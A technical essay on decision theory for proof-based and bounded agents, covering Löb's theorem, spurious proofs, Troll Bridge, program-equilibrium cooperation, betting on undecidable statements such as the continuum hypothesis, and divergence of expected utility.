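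If L is too small, A can choose badly. Suppose U runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The proof for the $10 note may then be longer than L while the proof for the $5 note still fits within it, and A takes the $5. No program can calculate a large enough L for every U. The long calculation could be any program that halts, so a program that calculated L would let us decide which programs halt.

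### Löb's theorem

Some agents stop searching as soon as they find a proof that seems to settle the choice. These agents can go wrong however large L is, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a theory such as PA or ZF, and φ any statement. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

T does not prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ, even though this statement only expresses trust in T's proofs. For example, ZF cannot prove "if ZF proves that Z never halts, then Z never halts", because by Löb's theorem ZF would then prove that Z never halts.

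The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Let T′ be T with "not φ" as an extra axiom.
2. T′ proves that T does not prove φ.
3. T does not prove φ exactly when T′ is consistent, and T′ can prove this equivalence. So T′ proves its own consistency.
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, T′ is inconsistent. So "not φ" contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

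### How a true statement can lead the agent to take the $5

*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that takes the $10 by default. It takes the $5 only if, for some x greater than y, it finds a proof of "if A = 5, then U = x, and if A = 10, then U = y". This agent can end up taking the $5 even though the $10 is worth more. To see why, let P be the statement "if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0".

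1. Suppose P has a proof of at most L symbols.
2. The agent then finds a proof of the kind it is looking for and takes the $5.
3. So U = 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because A is not 10 and an implication with a false "if" part is true.

This reasoning can be formalized in the theory, so the theory proves that if P has a proof of at most L symbols, then P is true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, described below, then shows that P has a proof. For large enough L, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

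A proof like this is called spurious. Its conclusion, that taking the $10 would pay nothing, is only vacuously true, because the proof leads the agent to reject the $10. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. It describes an agent that checks proofs supplied by someone else. A malicious supplier can make the agent choose badly by giving it a valid proof.

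Searching for short proofs first helps in this example because the honest proof about the $10 note is very short. But as *Embedded Agency* points out, making U harder to predict lengthens the honest proofs without making the spurious ones much longer. A little uncertainty doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can reason the same way about the case where it does.

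### Doing whatever you can prove you won't do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair, sometimes called playing chicken with the universe. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives it in this form (UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which Slepnev was trying to formalise):

1. If the theory proves "A is not a" for some action a, do a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u for which the theory proves "if A = a, then U = u".
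3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Suppose the theory proved the spurious statement "if A = 10, then U = 0". It also proves "if A = 10, then U = 10", so it would prove that A is not 10. The agent would then take the $10 in step 1, which would make that conclusion false. So if the theory proves only true statements, it does not prove the spurious one, and the agent takes the $10.

The agent can move on from step 1 only after establishing that no proof of "A is not a" exists, which no finite search can do. Slepnev therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, which determines whether a given search will ever succeed.

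A program can limit the length of proofs instead, but step 1 needs a higher limit than step 2. If step 2 allows proofs of up to L symbols, a spurious proof and a genuine one of that length combine into a proof of "A is not 10" with slightly more than 2L symbols. If step 1 doesn't search that far, step 2 can find a spurious proof.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies agents that have an oracle but leave out step 1. For each action, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. With possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, and ties going to the $10 note, the results include:

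| First payoff tried for the $5 note | First payoff tried for the $10 note | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

The good result in the middle row depends on how ties are broken. If ties went to the $5 note, the same order would lead the agent to take the $5. Benson-Tilsen proves that starting with the highest possible payoff for every action is the only strategy that guarantees the best result whatever the true payoffs are. This strategy has the same effect as Nesov's rule. If the theory proved that the agent would not take an action, it would also prove that the action leads to the highest payoff, which would make the action as attractive as possible.

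Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent deliberately prevents itself from predicting its own behaviour. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own program.

### Programs that cooperate if they can prove cooperation

Löb's theorem can also help agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting.

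The players can also be programs that read each other's source code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. When both players use it, neither would gain by switching to another program. But adding a comment to one copy makes both defect.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a more flexible program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

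```
DUPOC(k), given the text of an opponent:
    if some string of at most k symbols proves
        "the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k)",
        return cooperate
    otherwise, return defect
```

If DUPOC cooperates, it has proved that its opponent cooperates, so a defector can never take advantage of it.

When DUPOC plays against itself, a proof that one copy cooperates would apparently have to show that this copy finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so on forever. In talks to about 100 computer scientists in total, roughly 95% guessed that the proof searches would fail and both copies would defect.

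For large k, both copies cooperate. If there is a proof that they cooperate, they find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. The infinite regress never arises, because the proof of Löb's theorem uses a statement that refers to itself.

CUPOD cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though this rule looks more generous. The same reasoning applies, because a proof that they defect would make them defect.

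### The bounded form of Löb's theorem

The ordinary version of Löb's theorem only shows that a proof exists, and that proof might have more than k symbols. Critch's version deals with length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "DUPOC(k) cooperates with itself", and let f be a computable function. Suppose the theory proves, for all k, that

if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k).

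If f grows fast enough, there is a threshold K such that the theory proves p(k) for all k above K.

How fast f must grow depends on how long a proof the theory needs to verify another proof. If a statement has a proof of n symbols, the theory can prove that such a proof exists in at most E(n) symbols. For every constant M, f(k) must eventually exceed every multiple of E(M log k). Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems, so f(k) only has to outgrow every multiple of log k. For example, √k grows fast enough, but 50 log k does not.

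The logarithm appears because a general proof can be applied to a particular k in a few lines, and writing k takes about log k symbols. For DUPOC, f(k) = k, which easily meets the condition.

The theorem doesn't give the value of K, and the programs may behave differently when k is below K. If k is too small for any proof to fit, two copies of DUPOC defect. Critch and colleagues give a similar example with an opponent that always defects. CUPOD(10) cooperates with it because no proof of defection fits in 10 symbols, whereas CUPOD(10^9) finds a proof and defects.

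Critch also proves that two different programs with different limits, m and n, cooperate if both limits are large enough. Each program must cooperate when it proves that the other does, and extend its search by an amount that depends on the length of the opponent's text. If E(n) is proportional to n, 7ℓ² extra symbols are enough for an opponent of length ℓ.

Checking every string takes time exponential in k, but these results do not depend on the order of the search. Programs that tried the right proof first would cooperate almost at once.

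### Opponents that never halt

Let W be a program that runs Z and cooperates if Z halts. W never cooperates or defects, so a program that tried to predict W's choice by running it would never finish. DUPOC(k) instead reads W's text and searches for a proof that W cooperates. Since ZF is Σ1-sound, the search finds no such proof, and DUPOC(k) defects after finitely many steps. CUPOD(k) finds no proof that W defects, so it cooperates.

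Neither program determines that W runs forever. DUPOC also defects against a program that would cooperate after a calculation too long to verify in k symbols. Without the limit, DUPOC would search forever against W or a program that always defects.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) consider only programs that halt on one another. They settled what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD with the same limit, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns DUPOC into CUPOD and vice versa. Duclaux and colleagues chose a proof system in which this exchange turns every proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates. The proof is checked in Lean.

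| Match, for large k | Result |
|---|---|
| DUPOC and DUPOC | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | Both defect |
| DUPOC and CUPOD | DUPOC defects, CUPOD cooperates |
| DUPOC and W | DUPOC defects, W never acts |
| CUPOD and W | CUPOD cooperates, W never acts |

Other matches are still unsettled because a program may need to prove that its opponent's search fails, and such a proof can be longer than the search limit. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the theory would have proved something false. So it defects, but no proof of at most k symbols shows that it does.

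Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is CUPOD. It cooperates with DUPOC only because its search for such a proof fails. Whether DUPOC can prove, within the same limit, that the program cooperates depends on the open question of whether a theory can prove in about n symbols that none of its proofs of at most n symbols reaches a contradiction.

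### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents Sam Eisenstat's objection to proof-searching agents. An agent can stay where it is, for a payoff of 0, or cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10. But if the agent crosses and its theory is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. If the theory is ZF, the payoff for crossing is 10 − 20h.

Suppose the agent crosses exactly when ZF proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is 10". Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

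1. Suppose that ZF proves B and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if ZF proves that crossing pays 10. Together with B, this means that ZF proves that the agent does not cross.
3. ZF can also verify that the agent finds its proof and crosses. ZF is therefore inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

ZF can carry out this argument, so it proves "if ZF proves B, then B". By Löb's theorem, ZF proves B. Since ZF is consistent, the agent stays put, although the bridge would have been safe.

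Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, rather than to its refusal to cross. The agent has proved that if it crosses, h is 1, as if crossing could make ZF inconsistent. An agent that requires proof of safety couldn't cross this bridge anyway, because the bridge's safety depends on the consistency of the agent's own theory.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier version, without the troll. Eisenstat used it as a counterexample to the idea that proof length could distinguish an action's real consequences from spurious ones.

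### Troll Bridge for agents with credences

We might expect an agent that uses credences to cross. If its credence that Z halts is 1% whether or not it crosses, the expected payoff of crossing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

Demski's second version shows that credences alone do not solve the problem. The agent's credences are coherent, and it evaluates each action by its expected payoff given that it takes the action. This expected payoff is undefined if the agent has credence 0 that it will take the action, so the agent follows a version of Nesov's rule and immediately takes any such action. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if this rule is what makes the agent cross.

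1. Suppose the theory proves B. The agent's credence in B is then 1. Unless its credence in crossing is 0, the expected payoff of crossing is −10, which is worse than staying.
2. The agent therefore crosses only if its credence in crossing is 0, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. So B is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves B, and the agent refuses to cross.

The agent would refuse even if an explosion cost it only a millionth of a dollar, because it is certain of the explosion and never weighs the risk against the benefit. Demski considers this a clear mistake.

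Experience may not correct this reasoning. Demski describes an agent that uses logical induction and sometimes acts at random, facing a troll that also punishes random crossings. Demski says, without giving a proof, that this agent may cross safely for a long time and then stop once it finds the argument against crossing.

### Replies to Troll Bridge

One objection is that the result depends on an arbitrary detail of the agent's program, because the first argument fails if the agent crosses by default. Demski answers that we can change the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. This restores the conclusion, but it means each version of the problem is designed for a particular decision rule.

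Others defend the agent's reasoning. To cross, the agent would have to prove that crossing was safe. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. Someone who knows the agent's program and sees it start to cross should therefore expect an explosion. This defence works well for the agent that requires proof, but less well for the agent with credences, which could cross as a calculated risk and expects disaster only because it accepts the argument. As one commenter points out, an observer can treat the agent's action as evidence about its program, but the agent needs to know what its action would cause.

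The argument is short, so even an agent with limited computation might find it. Critch's theorem suggests that the argument can still work for limited searches, although Demski notes that this needs further assumptions. An agent could avoid the argument by deciding to stop thinking before reaching it, but Demski objects that the agent would have to stop very early, when its other credences were still unreliable.

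Demski's preferred solution is for the agent to learn from experience what its actions lead to, even when this conflicts with what it can prove about actions it doesn't take. An agent that has often crossed similar bridges safely would then cross this one. The drawback is that its expectations no longer follow from its theory, and Demski thinks any solution must have a similar drawback.

Löb's theorem causes a related difficulty when an agent builds a successor that uses the same theory. To trust the successor's proofs in general, the agent would have to prove that everything the theory proves is true, which a consistent theory cannot prove about itself. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that this problem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this by sketching conditions under which agents that maximise expected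 payoff would preserve their own way of making decisions.

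## Choosing when the payoff depends on an unevaluable term

In Troll Bridge, the payoff for crossing depends on h, which the agent's theory does not settle. Ordinary bets raise the same difficulty without a troll. Suppose someone offers three tickets, each of which pays $100 on one condition:

- The halting ticket pays if Z halts.
- The non-halting ticket pays if Z never halts.
- The CH ticket pays if the continuum hypothesis is true.

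### What could settle the bets

| Ticket | What would show that it wins | What would show that it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Halting | Z halts, or someone finds a contradiction in ZF | A proof from stronger axioms |
| Non-halting | A proof from stronger axioms | Z halts, or someone finds a contradiction in ZF |
| CH | New axioms that imply CH | New axioms that imply its negation |

Observation can settle the first two bets only if Z halts. Since Z runs forever, the owner of the halting ticket will wait forever without learning that the ticket is worthless. The owner of the non-halting ticket can collect only if the seller accepts an axiom that implies the consistency of ZF, such as the existence of an inaccessible cardinal. A seller who doubts ZF will doubt that axiom at least as much. The standard large cardinal axioms leave CH open, and set theorists disagree about the other candidate axioms,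 so perhaps nobody will ever settle the third bet.

The probability that a statement is true can therefore differ from the probability that its ticket pays. Someone who is 99% confident that Z never halts, but sees only a 20% chance that the seller will ever accept a proof of this, should pay at most $20 for the non-halting ticket. To compare rules for choosing, we can first set this problem aside and imagine an honest judge who knows which tickets win and pays at once.

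### Four rules applied to the three tickets

Consider four agents that use different rules:

1. The first searches for ZFC proofs for a year, then treats any statement it has not proved as false.
2. The second has a single credence in each statement: 1% that Z halts, 99% that it never halts and 50% that CH is true.
3. The third has a range of credences, from 0.1% to 5% that Z halts and from 20% to 80% that CH is true. It values each option at its lowest expected payoff over the range.
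4. The fourth has the second agent's credences but ignores any payment that no observation could trigger.

The most that each agent would pay is as follows.

| Rule | Halting ticket | Non-halting ticket | CH ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and default | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Single credence | $1 | $99 | $50 |
| Worst case over a range | $0.10 | $95 | $20 |
| Ignore what nobody can observe | $1 | $0 | $0 |

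The first agent would sell both the halting and the non-halting ticket for $1 each. Exactly one of them wins, so the agent receives $2, pays out $100 and loses $98. A better default is to assume that a program never halts unless someone proves that it does. The agent then values the tickets at $0 and $100, which is coherent but leaves no room for doubt about ZF. It also loses to anyone who can run programs for slightly longer. A bookmaker can look for programs that halt just after a year, buy a halting ticket on each for $1 and gain $99 every time. CH has no comparable default, because no search gives a reason to prefer either answer.

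**A single credence.** The second agent's prices obey the laws of probability, so no set of bets made at one time guarantees it a loss. Set theory's success so far gives some reason for a credence of about 1% that Z halts, but nothing similar supports 50% for CH. A logical inductor's price for the CH ticket could approach any value strictly between $0 and $100.

A bookmaker can also use a sequence of bets to guarantee that the agent loses money if well-chosen theorems can push the agent's credences up and down, as in Demski's result. Suppose the agent buys the CH ticket for $50. The bookmaker then reveals a theorem that lowers the agent's credence in CH to 1/3, so the agent sells the ticket back for $33.33 and loses $16.67. Another theorem can restore the credence to 1/2, letting the bookmaker repeat the cycle. A logical inductor's prices converge, which limits the total loss from such cycles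 when a program generates the order of the theorems.

**The worst case.** The third agent can be guaranteed to lose money without learning any mathematics. Someone tosses a fair coin and covers it. A matching ticket pays $100 if the coin shows heads and CH is true, or tails and CH is false. For any credence p in CH, the ticket wins with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2, so the agent will pay $49 for it.

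Once the coin is visible, the matching ticket has become a CH ticket if it shows heads, or a bet against CH if it shows tails. Both are worth $20 in the worst case, so the agent sells the ticket for $21 and loses $28. It could avoid the loss by foreseeing the sale and refusing the ticket, or by committing to keep the ticket, but that commitment means giving up the rule at the second step. The trick does not work with "Z halts" in place of CH, because tails would leave the agent with a ticket worth at least $95.

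Like an agent that uses the Choquet integral, this agent misses guaranteed gains. If it considers each offer separately, it declines a CH ticket for $40 and a later ticket against CH for $40, even though together they cost $80 and pay $100.

**Ignoring what nobody can observe.** Ignoring a bet because nobody can settle it is risky, since someone may be able to settle it later. De Finetti defined credences by the bets a person would accept, which suggests that a bet nobody can settle measures nothing. But suppose the fourth agent sells the non-halting ticket for $1 and later comes to accept inaccessible cardinals. It then owes $100 on a ticket that it was 99% confident would win. And if the imaginary judge knew whether CH was true, the agent would lose $98 by selling tickets for and against CH at $1 each.

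The rule is more reasonable for CH than for h. Adding CH or its negation to ZFC proves nothing new about any program's output, so in practice c can affect a payoff only through what people agree to count as settling it.

### Credences that sum to less than 1

The honest judge faces a further problem if the pluralists are right, because there may be no fact about which CH ticket wins. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, describes credences for someone who takes this possibility seriously. Let D(A) mean "it is determinate that A". Field starts with an ordinary probability distribution P and defines the person's credence in A as

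Q(A) = P(D(A)).

P itself is only a device for constructing Q. For example, suppose P gives these probabilities:

| Possibility | Probability |
|---|---|
| CH is determinately true | 10% |
| CH is determinately false | 20% |
| Neither | 70% |

The person then has a credence of 10% in CH and 20% in its negation. These add up to 30%, and the remaining 70% is the person's credence that CH has no determinate truth value. "CH or not CH" still has credence 1, because it is a theorem of classical logic and therefore determinately true.

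A bookmaker might buy a ticket on CH from this person for $10 and a ticket against CH for $20. If one of the tickets must pay, the person is certain to lose $70. But if a ticket pays only when its statement is determinately true, there is a 70% chance that neither pays, and both prices are fair. For this reason, Field denies that accepting "CH or not CH" commits anyone to ordinary probabilities for CH and its negation.

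The lowest credences in a range can also sum to less than 1, as the third agent's 20% for CH and 20% for its negation do. Field argues that this is a different phenomenon, because Q always satisfies

Q(A or B) ≥ Q(A) + Q(B) − Q(A and B),

and the lowest values in a range may not. His counterexample has the same structure as the matching ticket. Let A be "the coin shows heads" and B "the matching ticket wins". Each has probability 50% throughout the range. The lowest probability of both is 10%, so the inequality would require at least 90% for "A or B", but its lowest probability is 60%. A range can express uncertainty about a definite fact, whereas Field's missing probability expresses doubt that there is one.

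Stephen Leeds objects that we cannot coherently use set theory while regarding its concepts as indeterminate. Field replies that this attitude affects mathematical practice. A set theorist whose credences in CH and its negation sum to 1 may ask which is true and look for evidence. One who takes CH to be indeterminate will consider both possibilities worth developing, and may use CH in one application and its negation in another. Field's reply answers the charge that the view makes no practical difference, but it gives no reason to think that CH is indeterminate. Someone convinced that CH is determinately true or false can still have credences that sum to 1.

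The proposal gives ordinary probabilities for h. If there is a fact about what Z does at every step, "Z halts" is determinately true or determinately false, so credences of 1% and 99% cover every possibility. Only someone who doubts that the natural numbers are definite, as Hamkins's multiverse view allows, has reason to treat h like c.

### Indeterminate belief

*Paradox and Belief* (Caie, 2011) proposes another attitude, developed for paradoxes such as "this sentence is not true". A related puzzle concerns the sentence "Ann does not believe this sentence". Suppose Ann always knows what she believes. If she believes the sentence, she knows it is false and should stop believing it. If she does not believe it, she knows it is true and should believe it.

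To solve the puzzle, Caie drops the assumption that Ann either believes the sentence or does not. More generally, if a paradoxical statement is indeterminate, it should also be indeterminate whether a rational person believes it. Caie argues that the standard alternatives recreate the puzzle. For instance, if Ann rejects both the sentence and its negation, she definitely does not believe the sentence, which makes it true.

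If we extended this to c, it would be indeterminate whether a rational pluralist believes CH. The case for indeterminate belief is weaker here than it is for the paradoxes. CH is not about anyone's beliefs, so Ann's puzzle does not arise for it. Caie's argument also addresses people who already give up classical logic for the paradoxes, while Field keeps classical logic for set theory. And even if a buyer's belief is indeterminate, the buyer must still either pay for the CH ticket or keep the money.

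### Choosing at random and sticking to it

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) asks how to make a definite choice when something relevant to it is indeterminate. In the main example, a person enters a machine, and it is indeterminate whether the person who later comes out is the same one. The first person must decide whether to pay for an investment that benefits the second. Williams mentions incompleteness in mathematics as another case where philosophers speak of indeterminacy, but warns that different cases may call for different attitudes.

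A sharpening is an acceptable way of making every statement either true or false. Williams considers two rules:

- Caprice permits any option that is best on at least one sharpening.
- Randomize requires choosing at random, with each option's chance equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best.

Suppose the CH ticket costs $50, and CH is true on half the sharpenings. After the sale, the seller offers to buy the ticket back for $25.

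| Course of action | CH true | CH false |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the ticket | $0 | $0 |
| Buy it and keep it | +$50 | −$50 |
| Buy it and sell it back | −$25 | −$25 |

Buying the ticket is best on the sharpenings where CH is true, and selling it back is best on those where CH is false. Caprice, applied to each choice separately, therefore permits buying the ticket and then selling it back, which guarantees a loss of $25. Under Randomize, someone who randomizes separately at each choice has a 1/4 probability of this loss.

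Williams's remedy is to drop, after each choice, the sharpenings on which that choice was not best. After the purchase, only sharpenings on which CH is true remain, so the buyer keeps the ticket. Under this rule, the person refuses the ticket half the time and buys and keeps it the other half.

Adam Elga found a problem for the revised rule. Suppose the person can also take $1 to wait five minutes and then face the same choice. They know they will then buy with probability 1/2, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 50 + 1 = $26 if CH is true and 0.5 × (−50) + 1 = −$24 if it is false. Buying now is better if CH is true, and refusing now is better if it is false. The rule therefore forbids waiting, although waiting and then making either choice pays $1 more than making that choice now.

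One reply is to count "wait, then buy" and "wait, then refuse" as separate options, each of which is best on some sharpenings. This works here, but Williams points out that ordinary people cannot plan for everything that might happen after a delay. Another reply is that someone forced to choose can make up their mind arbitrarily and then stick to that judgement. For c, this would resemble adopting CH or its negation as an axiom, which Field thinks we can do "without danger of error".

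These rules don't change the advice about h. If "Z halts" is determinate, it has the same truth value on every sharpening, so someone unsure of that value faces ordinary uncertainty. If their credence that Z halts is 1%, they should pay up to $1 for the halting ticket.

### When to stop computing

None of these rules specifies how long to think before choosing. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) traces one approach to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1971 distinguished perfect, or "type I", rationality from "type II" rationality, which takes into account the time and effort that thinking requires.

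Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 if a distant digit of π is even. If our credence that the digit is even is 1/2, buying the ticket immediately has an expected profit of $10. If we calculate the digit first, we buy only when it is even, for an expected profit of 0.5 × $60 = $30. The calculation is therefore worth doing if it costs less than $20.

The same method shows that watching Z gains us very little. Suppose the non-halting ticket costs $95 and our credence that it wins is 99%, for an expected profit of $4. If running Z for another year has a one-in-a-billion chance of revealing a contradiction and saving us the $95, that year's run is worth about a hundred-thousandth of a cent. For the CH ticket, searching through ZFC proofs has no value, though thinking about new axioms might.

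*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) builds this cost into game theory. Players choose programs instead of actions, and their payoffs depend on the cost of the computation as well as on the outcome. In the digit example, "buy" would be worth $10 and "calculate, then decide" would be worth $30 minus the cost of calculating.

Such models need a value for a calculation before anyone has finished it. Good called estimates that depend on the time available for thought "dynamic probabilities". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that these estimates cannot be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation. It notes that Halpern and Pass nevertheless use probabilities for unfinished computations. Choosing the best program can also be harder than the original problem. For example, the computation needed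 to "run P until it halts, then decide" depends on whether P halts, which no general method can determine.

### Agents that follow hypotheses with a good record

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the need to find the best program in advance. Its agents face an endless sequence of decisions and learn from the rewards. In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory never refers to the rewards that the other options would have given.

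The agent considers a collection of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis names an option and promises a reward for taking it. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by taking the options it names. In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, its total shortfall on these tests must grow without limit.

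For example, suppose that in round t the agent can take either a certain reward x, which may change between rounds, or the binary digit of π at position 2^t. The hypothesis "take x, and expect x" never overestimates the reward, so the agent can estimate its reward at less than x only finitely many times. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the hypothesis "take the digit, and expect 0.49" does not overestimate the reward in the long run either, and the same is true for every other number below 1/2.

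The agent's estimates must therefore approach or exceed the larger of 1/2 and the certain reward x, and its average reward must keep up with them. It can do this only by taking the digit when x is below 1/2 and taking x when it is above 1/2, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare. If x is always 0.6, the agent learns to take it, whereas standard decision theory can only recommend calculating the digit.

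An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, up to its balance. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. So that each one gets further chances, the auction adds 1/(n × i²) to the ith account in round n. These allowances add up to infinity for each hypothesis, but the total paid out per round shrinks towards 0, so the agent's overestimates also average out to at most 0. The auction needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses, and an agent that considers every hypothesis within some time limit cannot, in general, stay within that limit.

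Because the theory uses only rewards actually received, it also handles problems in which the reward depends on the agent's own program. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice would always prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. An inductive agent gets 0 whenever it chooses the second option, so it learns to choose the first. Two such agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma can learn to cooperate, although the theory also allows many other outcomes.

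Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an efficient method can always identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least that level. If someone offered the agent the matching ticket every day, it would learn to stop buying at $49 and selling at $21, though it might lose money many times first. The theory doesn't help with a single bet, and Oesterheld and colleagues write that no theory of this kind could be used in practice to decide what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture.

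Another limit is that the agent's record does not distinguish a losing ticket from an unsettled one. Suppose that every day the agent can take either $1 or a new halting ticket, and that it records a reward of 0 for a ticket that has not paid. Since Z never halts, the agent eventually takes the $1 almost every day. But it would learn to pass up the non-halting ticket and the CH ticket in the same way if nobody ever paid out on them.

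### When expected utility does not converge

So far every payoff has had an upper limit. If payoffs have no upper limit, an agent that treats every program as a hypothesis may be unable to compare its options, even when deciding about a $100 ticket.

Suppose hypothesis n has probability 2^−n and a payoff of 2^n. Each hypothesis then adds 1 to the expected payoff, so the sum is infinite. Capping the payoffs at 100 reduces the sum to about 7.6. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) shows that giving larger payoffs much lower probabilities, instead of capping them, does not make expected utility converge if utility is computable and unbounded and the probabilities of the hypotheses have a positive computable lower bound.

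The proof uses numbers that grow like busy beaver numbers:

1. List all programs, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. For every computable function f, B(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many n. Otherwise, some program could use its own position m in the list to calculate a number larger than B(m) and output it, which is impossible.
2. Turn each program that outputs a number into a hypothesis on which the agent receives at least that much utility. Since utility is computable and unbounded, a program can carry out this conversion.
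3. The probability of the hypothesis made from program k is at least 1/q(k), for some computable function q that never decreases.
4. For infinitely many n, B(n) is greater than q(n). One of the first n programs outputs B(n), so its hypothesis has probability at least 1/q(n) and utility above q(n). It contributes more than 1 to the sum.

Infinitely many terms are therefore greater than 1, and the sum cannot converge. (If the large utilities are negative, the same argument gives infinitely many terms below −1.)

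de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that interact with their environment indefinitely. If utility is unbounded above in a way that a program can verify, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it is also unbounded below in this way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Buying the halting ticket and refusing it then have no expected utilities to compare. Subtracting one from the other does not help, because some hypotheses give enormous payoffs only to agents that buy the ticket, and others only to agents that refuse it.

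De Blanc suggests several remedies. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, but it would then give probability 0 to some environments that a program could produce. The theorem does not apply if the agent's utility depends on something other than its perceptions, though the sum might still diverge. An uncomputable utility function can also work. If the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility. The simplest remedy is to bound utility above and below, which guarantees that the sum converges.
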